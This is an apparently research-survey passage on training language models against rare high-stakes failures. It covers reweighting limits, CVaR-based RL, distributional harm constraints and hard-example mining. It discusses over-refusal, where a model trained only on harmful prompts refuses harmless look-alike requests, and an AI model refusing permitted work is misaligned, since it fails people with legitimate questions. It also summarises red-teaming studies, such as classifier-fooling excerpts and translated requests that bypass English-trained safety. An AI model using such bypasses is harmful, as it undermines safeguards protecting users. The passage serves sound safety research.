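With Llama3-8B, the chi-squared version raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 18.0% to 22.4%. Giving each whole response a single weight reached only 18.6%, which suggests that weighting spans separately mattered. The KL version reached 18.8% on MATH-500 and did better on elementary problems in Spanish, scoring 67.6% against the baseline's 66.0%. Each result comes from a single training run. The tests covered mathematics, science and coding but included no harmful prompts. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

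### Why weights can lose their effect

All of these methods except WDPO depend on example weights changing what the model learns, but the weights may not do so in a large model that trains for long enough.

Suppose a model has one parameter $a$, and it gets one training example right when $a=0$ and another when $a=1$. With a squared loss, the best $a$ is the weighted average of 0 and 1, so raising the second example's weight from 50% to 90% moves $a$ from 0.5 to 0.9. If the model instead has a separate parameter for each example, it can fit both exactly, and any positive weights give the same answer. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (Sagawa et al.) notes that a model with zero training loss is optimal for both the average and the worst-case objective.

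In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs using 17 weightings, ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected the classifiers early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data there was no clear relation between the weights and how often a model answered "dog". The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

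The shape of the logistic loss helps explain this. Once the margin $m$ is large, the loss on an example is about $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

When the loss has an exponential tail, a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the margin by 5.5. That matters when margins are around 3, but not when they have grown to several hundred. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally describe how the effect fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* argues that the exponential tail causes this, and proposes losses that shrink more slowly. With a loss of $1/m^2$, for example, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin $m$ by 16, however large the margin is.

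Adaptive weights don't solve the problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that repeatedly reweight the training examples, including group DRO. When a linear model with more parameters than examples is trained with squared loss, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the examples exactly, so every method that reaches zero training error ends at the same model as minimizing the average loss.

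Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, provided the example weights converge to fixed positive values and the learning rate is small. They also show that regularization helps only if it is strong enough to clearly lower performance on the training data.

### Whether preference training runs that long

These results describe models that fit their training data almost perfectly, and much preference training stops well before that. Mandal and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, making two passes over the data for their reward models and one for their policies. During the first pass every pair is new to the model, so its accuracy on each batch should be close to its test accuracy, which was about 61% for Gemma after ordinary DPO. The weights did have an effect, since a large radius lowered reward-model accuracy by more than 10 points. *A Short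 Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) likewise reports that weights still influence generalization when training stops early.

Even a model that ranks nearly every pair correctly may not have trained long enough for weights to stop mattering. The small Brazilian model in an earlier section ranked nearly every pair correctly with an average margin of only 1.03. If most pairs had margins close to this, their losses would be about 0.3 and their loss-based weights would be nearly equal. A fixed severity weight of 10 could still have made a difference. At large margins, it has the same effect as lowering the margin by 2.3.

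Longer training could remove that effect too. The DPO loss keeps falling as margins grow. IPO has a target margin, but a flexible enough policy can reach it on every pair regardless of the weights. Reweighting has the same limit in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because a perfectly flexible policy faces no trade-off between prompts.

Weights are therefore most useful when a model has limited capacity or limited training. A developer can check for this by training two copies of the model, one with ordinary weights and one that counts high-stakes pairs ten times, and comparing their responses to new high-stakes prompts at several points during training. If the second copy is better early on but the gap then closes, the developer can stop sooner or use stronger regularization. If there is never a gap, the model probably needs new examples rather than more weight on the ones it has.

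## Optimizing the worst responses instead of the average response

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses throughout training, so a developer can optimize the worst of them directly instead of reweighting existing data. The usual objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst X% of cases, where the developer chooses X. A case can be a prompt, a response or a combination of the two, and this choice determines what CVaR protects.

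### Two different tails

Suppose a model gives a dangerous number of paracetamol tablets once in a thousand responses, and gives bad advice about the swallowed farm chemical 60% of the time. The first is a rare bad response to a prompt that usually goes well. The second is a prompt that usually goes badly. The table shows the share of good responses by three measures, before training and after each of two possible improvements:

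| | Average | Worst half of prompts | Worst 0.1% of responses to each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 69.95% | 40% | 0% |
| Farm chemical failures fall to 5% | 97.45% | 95% | 0% |
| Paracetamol failures fall to zero | 70% | 40% | 50% |

Fixing the paracetamol answer does not improve the result for the worst half of prompts, because that half contains only the farm chemical prompt. Nearly fixing the farm chemical answer leaves the last column unchanged, since the worst response in a thousand is still bad. A developer who optimized only one tail could leave the other failure uncorrected.

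A third option is to pool the responses to all prompts and take the worst ones. Here the pool would contain 600 bad responses about the farm chemical for each one about paracetamol, so most of the responses taken would come from the hard prompt unless the reward model scored the overdose as much worse.

### From CVaR to a policy gradient

Let $Z$ be the reward of a random response and $\alpha$ the fraction to protect. For rewards, where low values are bad, the earlier formula for CVaR becomes

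$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

As before, the best threshold $\eta$ is the value at the edge of the tail. Suppose nine responses score 5, one scores −10, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The worst two score −10 and 5, so the threshold is 5 and the CVaR is −2.5.

Only responses below the threshold affect this objective, so for a batch of $B$ responses with rewards $R_i$ and an estimated threshold $\hat\eta$, the policy gradient is roughly

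$$\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat\eta}(R_i-\hat\eta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

In the example, the bad response has a multiplier of −7.5 and the other nine have a multiplier of 0, so training makes the bad response less likely but doesn't directly reinforce any of the good ones.

This gradient wastes most of the samples the developer generates. With $\alpha=1\%$, at most two responses in a batch of 200 contribute to it.

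The signal also vanishes when failures are more common than $\alpha$ and all have the same score, because the threshold then equals that score and every multiplier is zero. This happens to the farm chemical prompt in the last column of the table, where 60% of the responses fail and the tail covers only 0.1%. The result is the same as for a silent prompt in GRPO, but here it can happen even when 40% of the responses are good.

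### When the reward model chooses the tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). At level $\alpha$, it equals the lowest expected reward possible after reweighting the responses, if no response can have more than $1/\alpha$ times its normal weight. Its ambiguity set caps individual weights, whereas a divergence ball limits the overall distance from the training distribution.

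CVaR can magnify errors in the reward by the same factor. Suppose a reward model scores one kind of harmless response 10 points too low, and these responses make up 1% of the output and are already in the tail. The error lowers the average reward by 0.1, but with $\alpha=5\%$ it lowers the CVaR by 2, which is 20 times as much.

Selecting the lowest-scoring responses also tends to select the reward model's mistakes. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and the reward model gives very low scores to 90% of these and to 2% of the harmless ones. Then 69% of the very low scores belong to harmless responses, and training will mostly suppress those. Giving a harmful response a high score is a worse mistake for safety, because that response is never selected.

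In Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, the errors start in the preference labels. A flipped label changes the estimated reward, which can change both the ranking of policies and which outcomes count as the tail. For their algorithm, they prove an upper bound on regret, the total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best policy:

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha}\Big)$$

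Here $K$ is the number of comparisons, $C$ is the largest number of labels an adversary can flip, $d$ is the number of reward features, and $\kappa$ measures how sharply preferences respond to differences in reward. The first part of the bound applies even when all labels are clean, and the flips add the second part. Moving from the average ($\alpha=1$) to the worst 5% multiplies the first part by about 4.5 and the second by 20.

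The result is mainly theoretical. It assumes that rewards are linear in known features, and the experiments simulate attacks on sequential decision problems, not on language models. The algorithm's defence would also suit rare prompts poorly. It gives less weight to comparisons whose features are poorly estimated, because a flipped label does the most damage there, and in preference data these would often be comparisons about rare kinds of prompt.

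### Negative reviews and toxic comments

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) described an early application to language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, first presented in 2024. They trained GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to complete the opening of a text in a positive or non-toxic way. The openings came from IMDB film reviews and two datasets of more or less toxic text, Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts. Sentiment and toxicity classifiers supplied the rewards.

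The method keeps the lowest-scoring responses in a batch that covers many prompts, so its tail is pooled over both prompts and responses. A model trained only on its failures might never learn to produce good responses. To avoid this, the team first fine-tuned the model on positive or non-toxic text, then began reinforcement learning with the whole batch and gradually narrowed it to the worst responses.

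Chaudhary and colleagues report that their risk-averse models scored better than models trained with ordinary RLHF over all prompts, including the most negative and toxic ones. For one opening that called a film awful, the RLHF continuation scored −1.50 and the risk-averse one +0.69. For an insulting comment, the scores were −3.47 and +0.49.

In the film example, the opening called the film awful and its plot stupid, then ended with the words "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which raised the classifier's score but made the review contradict itself. The rewards measured sentiment and toxicity, so a higher average doesn't show that the models became more helpful.

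### Looking for bad responses on purpose

As training succeeds, the policy writes fewer bad responses, and reinforcement learning has fewer chances to suppress the rest. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, dealt with this by training a second model to produce the responses that the policy should avoid. Their method, RePULSe, aims at the distribution

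$$\sigma(y\mid x)\propto\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-k\,r(x,y)}$$

which favours responses that have low rewards but that the policy might still write. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 scores −7 and the rest score 5. With $k=1$, the bad responses make up 94% of this distribution. Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample responses from the policy and apply an ordinary reinforcement learning update.
2. Sample responses from the second model, and use importance weights to correct for the difference between its distribution and $\sigma$.
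3. Lower the policy's probability of writing those responses.
4. Update the second model so that it follows the policy as the policy changes.

The method focuses on the tail of bad responses to each prompt, but doesn't give extra weight to prompts that usually lead to bad responses.

In a toy experiment, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, few enough to calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly, then barely reduced it further. RePULSe reduced it much further with almost the same average reward.

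The larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with responses of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with up to 100. Both models trained on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. The baselines were PPO, REINFORCE (a simpler policy-gradient method), versions of REINFORCE that penalize low rewards more heavily, and a version of RePULSe that looks for bad responses among the policy's own samples. Every method could draw the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates.

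Zhao and colleagues counted a response as bad if its reward was below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger one. They read examples to choose thresholds below which most responses were plainly bad. On new prompts, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between bad responses and average reward after the KL penalty. With the smaller model, this advantage appeared only where bad responses were already relatively rare. RePULSe also appeared to reduce the success of an automated attack, although the test used only ten prompts.

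The reward model's scores still determine which responses training suppresses. The team noticed that nonsense and irrelevant text usually scored low too, though not below the thresholds, so some of the training may suppress useless but harmless responses. Average reward also isn't a separate measure of helpfulness.

The method worked best when the policy had almost finished learning. With a weaker KL penalty, which lets the policy keep improving longer, baselines that trained for twice as many passes did much better than the method. Zhao and colleagues also warn that because the second model's purpose is to write harmful responses, a capable version could do serious damage if someone stole or leaked it.

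### Constraining the whole distribution of harm

A developer can also train separate models to score helpfulness and harm. Safe RLHF, for example, maximizes the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, very safe responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replaced the average with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. Let $Q_\pi(u)$ be the cost that a share $u$ of policy $\pi$'s responses do not exceed, so $Q_\pi(0.95)$ marks the start of the most harmful 5%. Their method, RAD, requires

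$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)-Q_{\pi_\theta}(u),\,0\big)\,du\ \ge\ c$$

The left side adds up the reductions in cost compared with the reference model, weighted by $w(u)$. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, while CVaR weights cover only the most harmful part.

The constraint counts reductions in cost but doesn't subtract increases. Suppose the reference model's costs are 0, 2 and 10 for the safest, middle and most harmful thirds of its responses, and the new policy's are −30, 2 and 15. With equal weights, the left side is 10, the value of $c$ in the experiments, even though the cost of the most harmful third has risen. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the full guarantee requires such increases to disappear, and say they usually do as training converges.

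The costs cover all prompts and responses together, so the tail is pooled. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and repeated each run with three seeds. Safe RLHF, the main baseline, used the same reward and cost models. The trained cost model judged safety on new BeaverTails prompts, and GPT-4o-mini compared responses to the adversarial requests in HarmBench:

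| Weights | Safe responses on BeaverTails | HarmBench wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF | Helpfulness reward compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Equal | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% | Similar |
| Rising linearly with cost rank | 94% | 34% / 37% / 29% | Lower |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% | Similar |
| CVaR | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% | Lower |
| One high quantile | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% | Lower |

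CVaR weights produced the largest number of safe responses but made the model less helpful. They also reduced the measured harm of the most harmful responses while raising the average above Safe RLHF's. Exponential weights look like a better compromise in these tests, with nearly as many safe responses and similar helpfulness. The paper describes RAD as consistently safer than the baselines, but two RAD versions in the table produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF.

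The BeaverTails results come from the cost model that guided the training, so they can't reveal harms that the model fails to recognize. The advantage was smaller under the independent judge. With CVaR weights, the win and loss rates differed by less than 4 points, while each rate varied by 7 or 8 points between seeds. The version that targets one high quantile had the worst safety score on BeaverTails but won more often than it lost on HarmBench, so which weights look safest depends on the test.

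### The worst prompts at each level of severity

Optimizing for the worst case can also apply to comparisons between responses. In a preference game, two policies answer the same prompt, and the one whose response a judge prefers wins. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against its own samples and scored each response by how it did against the opponents it was least likely to beat.

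Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating three quarters of its opponents and a 10% chance of beating the rest. Its average is 70%, but its CVaR over the worst quarter is 10%. A response with a 60% chance against every opponent has an average and a CVaR of 60%, so it scores higher under the risk-averse objective despite its lower average.

The paper describes applying a risk measure to prompts, the policy's sampled responses, groups or opponents. Applying it to prompts or responses changes how training approaches the best policy for each prompt, but not what that policy is. Applying it to groups or opponents changes which responses are best. The main experiments applied it to opponents.

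The team trained Gemma-2 2B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels both helpfulness and the severity of harm. The evaluation used a different tail from the training, since it measured results on the worst prompts. A policy won a comparison only if a judge preferred its response and a cost model also rated it safer. The table shows the win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts, averaged over eight opponents:

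| Training | Random prompts | Helpfulness and safety conflict | Most severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Average objective, one opponent sample | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| CVaR, worst 25% of opponents | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% of opponents | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| Exponential weights on opponents | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |

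The CVaR policies did better on random prompts but slightly worse at both levels of severity. Only the version with strong exponential weights improved in all four columns. Each figure is based on only 12 or 13 prompts, and the results on random prompts varied by around 10 points.

The baseline in the table also trained against only one opponent sample at a time, while the risk-averse policies used eight, so some of the gain may come from the extra samples. Compared with a baseline trained on the average objective with eight samples, the risk-averse policies had safety win rates 1 to 3 points higher on random prompts, and the judge preferred their responses no less often. Horwitz and colleagues report that this stronger baseline did fall behind on the worst prompts in both severity groups.

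Training and testing used the same kind of preference judge, but only testing used the harm cost model. The safety results are therefore less likely to be inflated by a policy that has learned to exploit the preference judge.

The paper also reports that "group DRO" over severity levels did slightly worse than the risk-averse games. According to the appendix, the plain version used fixed weights in the ratio 1:2:4:8, from safe examples to the most severe, so the weights didn't adapt to whichever group was doing worst. A second version, which took a CVaR over the same groups, is closer to group DRO. It also did worse than the risk-averse games, but because the groups were severity levels, the result doesn't show how well group DRO would work with harm categories.

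### One model with an adjustable level of risk

The right value of $\alpha$ may differ between a medical service and a tool for writing stories. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a developer can adjust $\alpha$ after training. The objective uses the tail of the responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so a rare prompt still has little weight.

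A small network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and risk level. With $\alpha=0.1$, each response above the predicted threshold pushes it up by one unit, and each response below pushes it down by nine. The pushes balance when 10% of the responses are below the threshold. The network therefore learns the threshold over many batches, and the method doesn't have to estimate it from each one.

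The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, with five seeds. The baselines were policies trained for one fixed risk level using the earlier method of Chaudhary and colleagues. The safety scores below come from a harm cost model and cover prompts from 19 harm categories. The sentiment scores are for completing film reviews. Higher is better for both:

| Policy | Safety, worst 20% of responses | Safety, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
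|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained for the worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Adjustable policy | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

For safety, training on the worst 10% gave better results in both columns. For sentiment, there was a trade-off. Training for the worst 90%, which is close to the average objective, gave a high overall score but left the worst 20% of responses with lower scores than before training. The sentiment scores varied by about 0.25 between seeds, so the 0.10 drop in the wider average could be due to chance.

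None of these scores measures helpfulness, so the tests would not show whether a model could earn a good safety score by saying very little. Liu and colleagues also checked safety with a separate language model as the judge. On the harm prompts, fixed-risk policies trained for exactly the tested level won 52% to 56% of comparisons against the adjustable policy, although the cost model had rated them almost equal. The researchers acknowledge that human evaluation is still needed, and suggest having people score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores.

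They also leave open how to choose $\alpha$, and no field that uses CVaR seems to have an agreed procedure for this. For medical and legal uses, they recommend restricting users to a range of values that the developer has tested. The smallest value they used in training was 0.1, which is large compared with many dangerous failure rates. If one response in a thousand recommends a dangerous number of paracetamol tablets, those responses make up only 1% of the worst 10%. They would strongly influence training only if the reward model scored them far below the rest of the tail. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.001 would focus training on them, but it would then take about a thousand sampled responses to the question to get one in the tail.

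## Finding hard prompts and adding them to the training data

In hard-example mining, developers search for prompts the model handles badly and add them to the training data, whereas reweighting changes how strongly the model learns from prompts they already have. In most published experiments, mining reduced the kinds of failures the search had found. There is less evidence that it reduces other kinds, and training only on harmful requests can teach a model to refuse harmless ones.

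### What new examples can do that weights cannot

Example weights $w_i$ only rescale the gradients of existing examples, so they can't add prompts in Tigrinya to a dataset that has none. They also do little when a kind of prompt has only a few examples. Suppose 5 of 10,000 pairs have prompts about emergencies, written in Tigrinya. Counting each of them 100 times raises their share of the total weight from 0.05% to 4.8%, and so does collecting 495 similar pairs. Collecting new pairs helps more because the model then has to handle 500 different messages, whereas it can lower its loss on the reweighted pairs by memorizing five answers.

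The weights make training noisier too. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which estimates how many equally weighted examples would give an equally precise average. It falls from 10,000 to about 1,840 with the weights and rises to 10,495 with the new pairs. This advantage depends on variety, since 495 paraphrases of the original five messages would teach the model little more than the weights do.

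New examples can also contain responses that the model never writes, so they can help on prompts where every GRPO sample fails.

### The mining loop

Suppose a developer discovers that a model sometimes confuses two medicines with similar names. One round of mining has six steps:

1. Collect candidate failures. They can come from user conversations, from people or language models trying to provoke mistakes, or from repeated samples on existing prompts.
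2. Confirm them. Here a pharmacist would check that the model's answer really is wrong and discard the false alarms.
3. Find good responses. If some of the model's own samples are good, the developer can pair a good one with a bad one for DPO. If none are, someone has to write a response for supervised fine-tuning.
4. Add harmless look-alikes, which resemble the failures but need a different response. For the medicines, these could be questions where the two names appear together and there is no confusion to warn about.
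5. Retrain the model on the new examples mixed with ordinary data, so that it keeps its other skills.
6. Test it on kinds of failure that were absent from training, as well as on ordinary prompts and new look-alikes.

The developer then searches again, because the retrained model will fail on different prompts.

The sixth step requires planning how to split the prompts between training and the test. If the developer knows of 50 pairs of easily confused names, they could use 40 for mining and training and keep the other 10 for the test. Splitting the prompts at random would put questions about the same two medicines in both training and the test, and memorized answers would then look like a general improvement. Brito and colleagues followed the same principle in their experiment when they left out every request about one group of people.

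Mistakes in the second and third steps can make the model worse, because the search concentrates on unusual cases, where labels are often wrong.

### Injuries in fan fiction

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of the loop in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They wanted a system that would continue a story without ever injuring a character. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A separate 304-million-parameter classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury and rejected it if the estimate was too high. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

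The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then searched for its failures in three rounds. First, contractors wrote 1,492 excerpts to fool it, about half of which contained injuries. GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful ones to produce another 12,514. Finally, contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier, removing one ordinary excerpt for each new one added so that dataset size couldn't explain any difference.

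| Test | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a new failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a new failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Missed injuries in ordinary excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Contractors needed about twice as long to beat the final classifier. Some of the gain carried over to failures found with a different search method. A classifier trained only on the first two rounds, which included no data from the tool, was already harder to beat with the tool.

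The test on ordinary excerpts showed no improvement, but it was unlikely to detect one. Two misses in 2,447 injuries are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. People had to label more than 100,000 excerpts to find those injuries, so a test large enough to detect a halving of the miss rate would have been very expensive.

Four months later, Ziegler (2022) reviewed the work more critically in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Redwood Research, which ran the project, had hoped for a system with no detectable failures and regretted that its first announcement had been too positive. A researcher had since spent about 40 minutes writing a passage with an explicit, fatal injury, and the final classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, below the 0.18% threshold for rejection.

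According to the review, the mined examples didn't help more for several reasons. The team had asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the excerpt injurious, so most of the examples were borderline, with injuries only implied, and training on them did little for blatant cases. The team also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, which let many of them keep repeating a trick that worked. And the classifier was too small to learn much from the mined data. With a threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of held-out examples from the tool as harmless, even though most examples of this type contained injuries.

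Redwood Research also suspects that much of the measured gain came from telltale signs in the excerpts people wrote to fool the classifier. These excerpts may share odd phrasing, and a classifier can learn to flag that phrasing without getting better at recognizing injuries. This would explain why the new failures took longer to find while the failure rate on ordinary excerpts stayed the same. More frequent retraining might have helped, because excerpts with obvious signs would have stopped fooling the classifier and contractors would have had to write more natural ones.

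### Sorting failures by how often they happen

The third step of the loop depends on whether the model ever gets a case right. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, built this distinction into the training of a safety classifier with 4 billion parameters. The classifier reads a prompt or a response and labels its intent, its risk category and whether it is safe. After a first stage of training, the team ran the classifier three times on each training example and treated the example according to the result:

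- Three correct labels: leave it out of further training.
- No correct labels: use supervised fine-tuning on a correct label with written reasoning, because DPO would have no correct sample to prefer.
- One or two correct labels: use DPO on pairs of the classifier's own correct and incorrect outputs.

Three runs sort examples only roughly. An example that the classifier gets right 20% of the time has a 51% chance of being misclassified in all three runs, and one that it gets right 90% of the time has a 27% chance of being misclassified at least once.

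The team measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are really unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1. The last row averages the mean scores on ten sets of prompts and seven sets of responses, and the other rows show four of the prompt benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before mining | After supervised training | After DPO |
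|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 0.702 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| S-Eval | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.943 |
| ToxicChat | 0.723 | 0.660 | 0.697 |
| XSTest | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| Average | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.878 |

Supervised training on the persistent failures raised the average by only 0.004 and clearly lowered scores on two of these benchmarks. One was XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. DPO raised the average more and recovered most of those losses, but the lowest of the 17 scores still fell slightly, from 0.702 before mining to 0.697 at the end.

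Liu and colleagues did not compare training on mined examples with the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen ones, so some of the gain may have come from longer training. They also did not separate benchmarks that tested failures similar to those in the mined data from benchmarks that didn't, so the results can't show how far the improvement extended beyond those kinds of failure.

### Errors in the reward model

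A policy can't learn to respond well if the reward model prefers the wrong response, so a developer may need to mine the reward model's failures first. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe an automatic way to do this, called REFORM. It starts from a preference pair and looks for a new version of either response that the reward model misjudges. Write $y_w'$ for a new response that should still count as good and $y_l'$ for one that should still count as bad. A failure is a case where

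$$r(x,y_w')<r(x,y_l)\qquad\text{or}\qquad r(x,y_w)<r(x,y_l')$$

The method searches for two kinds of reward model failure: good responses that score too low and bad responses that score too high. To find the first kind, it uses a policy trained on the preferences to propose likely next words, and uses the reward model's scores to favour words that lower the reward. To find the second kind, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours words that raise the reward. It then adds the failures to the dataset with the correct labels and trains a new reward model from scratch.

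REFORM starts with the 5% of training pairs that have the lowest loss, on the grounds that these influence the reward model most. Loss-based reweighting would give those pairs the least weight. The two approaches are compatible because a reward model can rank a pair correctly with high confidence and still misjudge a slightly different version of it.

In the experiments, the new pairs enlarged two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and BeaverTails, by 10% each. Pathmanathan and Huang changed the good responses in the test pairs in four ways: adding unnecessary words, capitalizing harmful words, repeating them or misspelling them. On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary ones, though they did slightly worse with capitalization. On unchanged pairs, the new models were less accurate than ordinary ones, scoring 62.7% instead of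 63.3% on Anthropic's data and 67.0% instead of 68.8% on BeaverTails. These are differences of 3 and 9 pairs out of 512.

The four changes are a weak test of new kinds of failure. The mined examples printed in the paper include wordy, misspelled and oddly capitalized responses, so the training data already covered at least three of the four. None of the tests involved a rare subject or language. The team also skipped the second step of the loop for the training data because of cost, so nobody checked that each "good" variant was still good. They suggest adding a round of human labelling.

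### Languages left out of training

Work on languages provides the clearest evidence that mined data can help with new kinds of prompt. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) begins by showing that English tests can miss failures. Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, gave no harmful answers to 200 harmful requests in English but gave harmful answers to 13.7% of their translations.

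To produce training data in many languages, the team turned harmful English requests into templates by replacing the dangerous words with blanks. A language model translated the templates and filled the blanks, sometimes with names of local groups or events. Filling the same blanks with harmless words produced harmless prompts with nearly identical wording. Other language models checked the results. The 2,500 original requests yielded training and test prompts in 44 languages. The team put 500 of those requests and all their variants in the test set, so no version of a test request could appear in training.

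They trained several models on refusals of the harmful requests and helpful answers to the harmless ones, mixed with general instruction data, and then applied DPO to the models' own responses. The main test used a separate set of 200 requests in 60 languages, 16 of which were not in the training data. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers to translated requests:

| Model | Trained languages, before → after | Left-out languages, before → after |
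|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

The gains carried over almost completely to the left-out languages, which included Armenian, Basque, Irish and Nepali, so the models had not just learned to refuse particular phrases in particular languages. But the training and test requests both covered common types of harm, so the experiment doesn't test whether the gains carry over to new types of harm.

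The averages also hide some bad results. In Hausa, which was left out of training, Apertus still gave harmful answers to 6.9% of requests afterward, down from 11.1%. In Amharic, Olmo's rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the trained languages. Perhaps the original model was so weak in Amharic that it rarely produced a harmful answer, and training made its responses more coherent before it made them safe. Olmo's rates before training were also low in Armenian and Georgian, where it may be equally weak. Tigrinya is related to Amharic and uses the same script, so a developer who wants to protect people writing in Tigrinya would need to test it separately.

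### How harmful prompts alone shift the boundary

Training only on harmful prompts gives a model an easy way to succeed, which is to refuse more often in general. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability $p=\sigma(z+b)$, where $z$ measures how dangerous the prompt looks and $b$ is the model's overall tendency to refuse. With the usual logistic loss, an example whose correct response is a refusal pushes $b$ up in proportion to $1-p$, and an example that deserves an answer pushes it down in proportion to $p$. If every training example is harmful, all the pushes go up. Here is the effect of raising $b$ by 3:

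| Prompt | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Mined harmful request | 30% | 90% |
| Harmless request that resembles it | 10% | 69% |
| Ordinary harmless request | 0.1% | 2% |

The mined failures are mostly gone, and a test on ordinary requests would show a loss of only two points. But the model would be nearly useless to people with harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Adding the look-alikes to the training data prevents this. At the new value of $b$, a look-alike pushes $b$ down with a strength of 0.69, while a harmful request pushes it up with a strength of 0.10. To do well on both, the model has to change $z$ by learning what distinguishes the two kinds of request.

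Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about a request before answering it. They taught it the format with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, then trained it with GRPO. Of the 2,000 harmful prompts available for GRPO, 800 came from an automated search for prompts that the partly trained model handled badly. When they used only harmful prompts and a safety reward, the reward soon stopped rising, the responses became very short, and the model refused harmless requests too.

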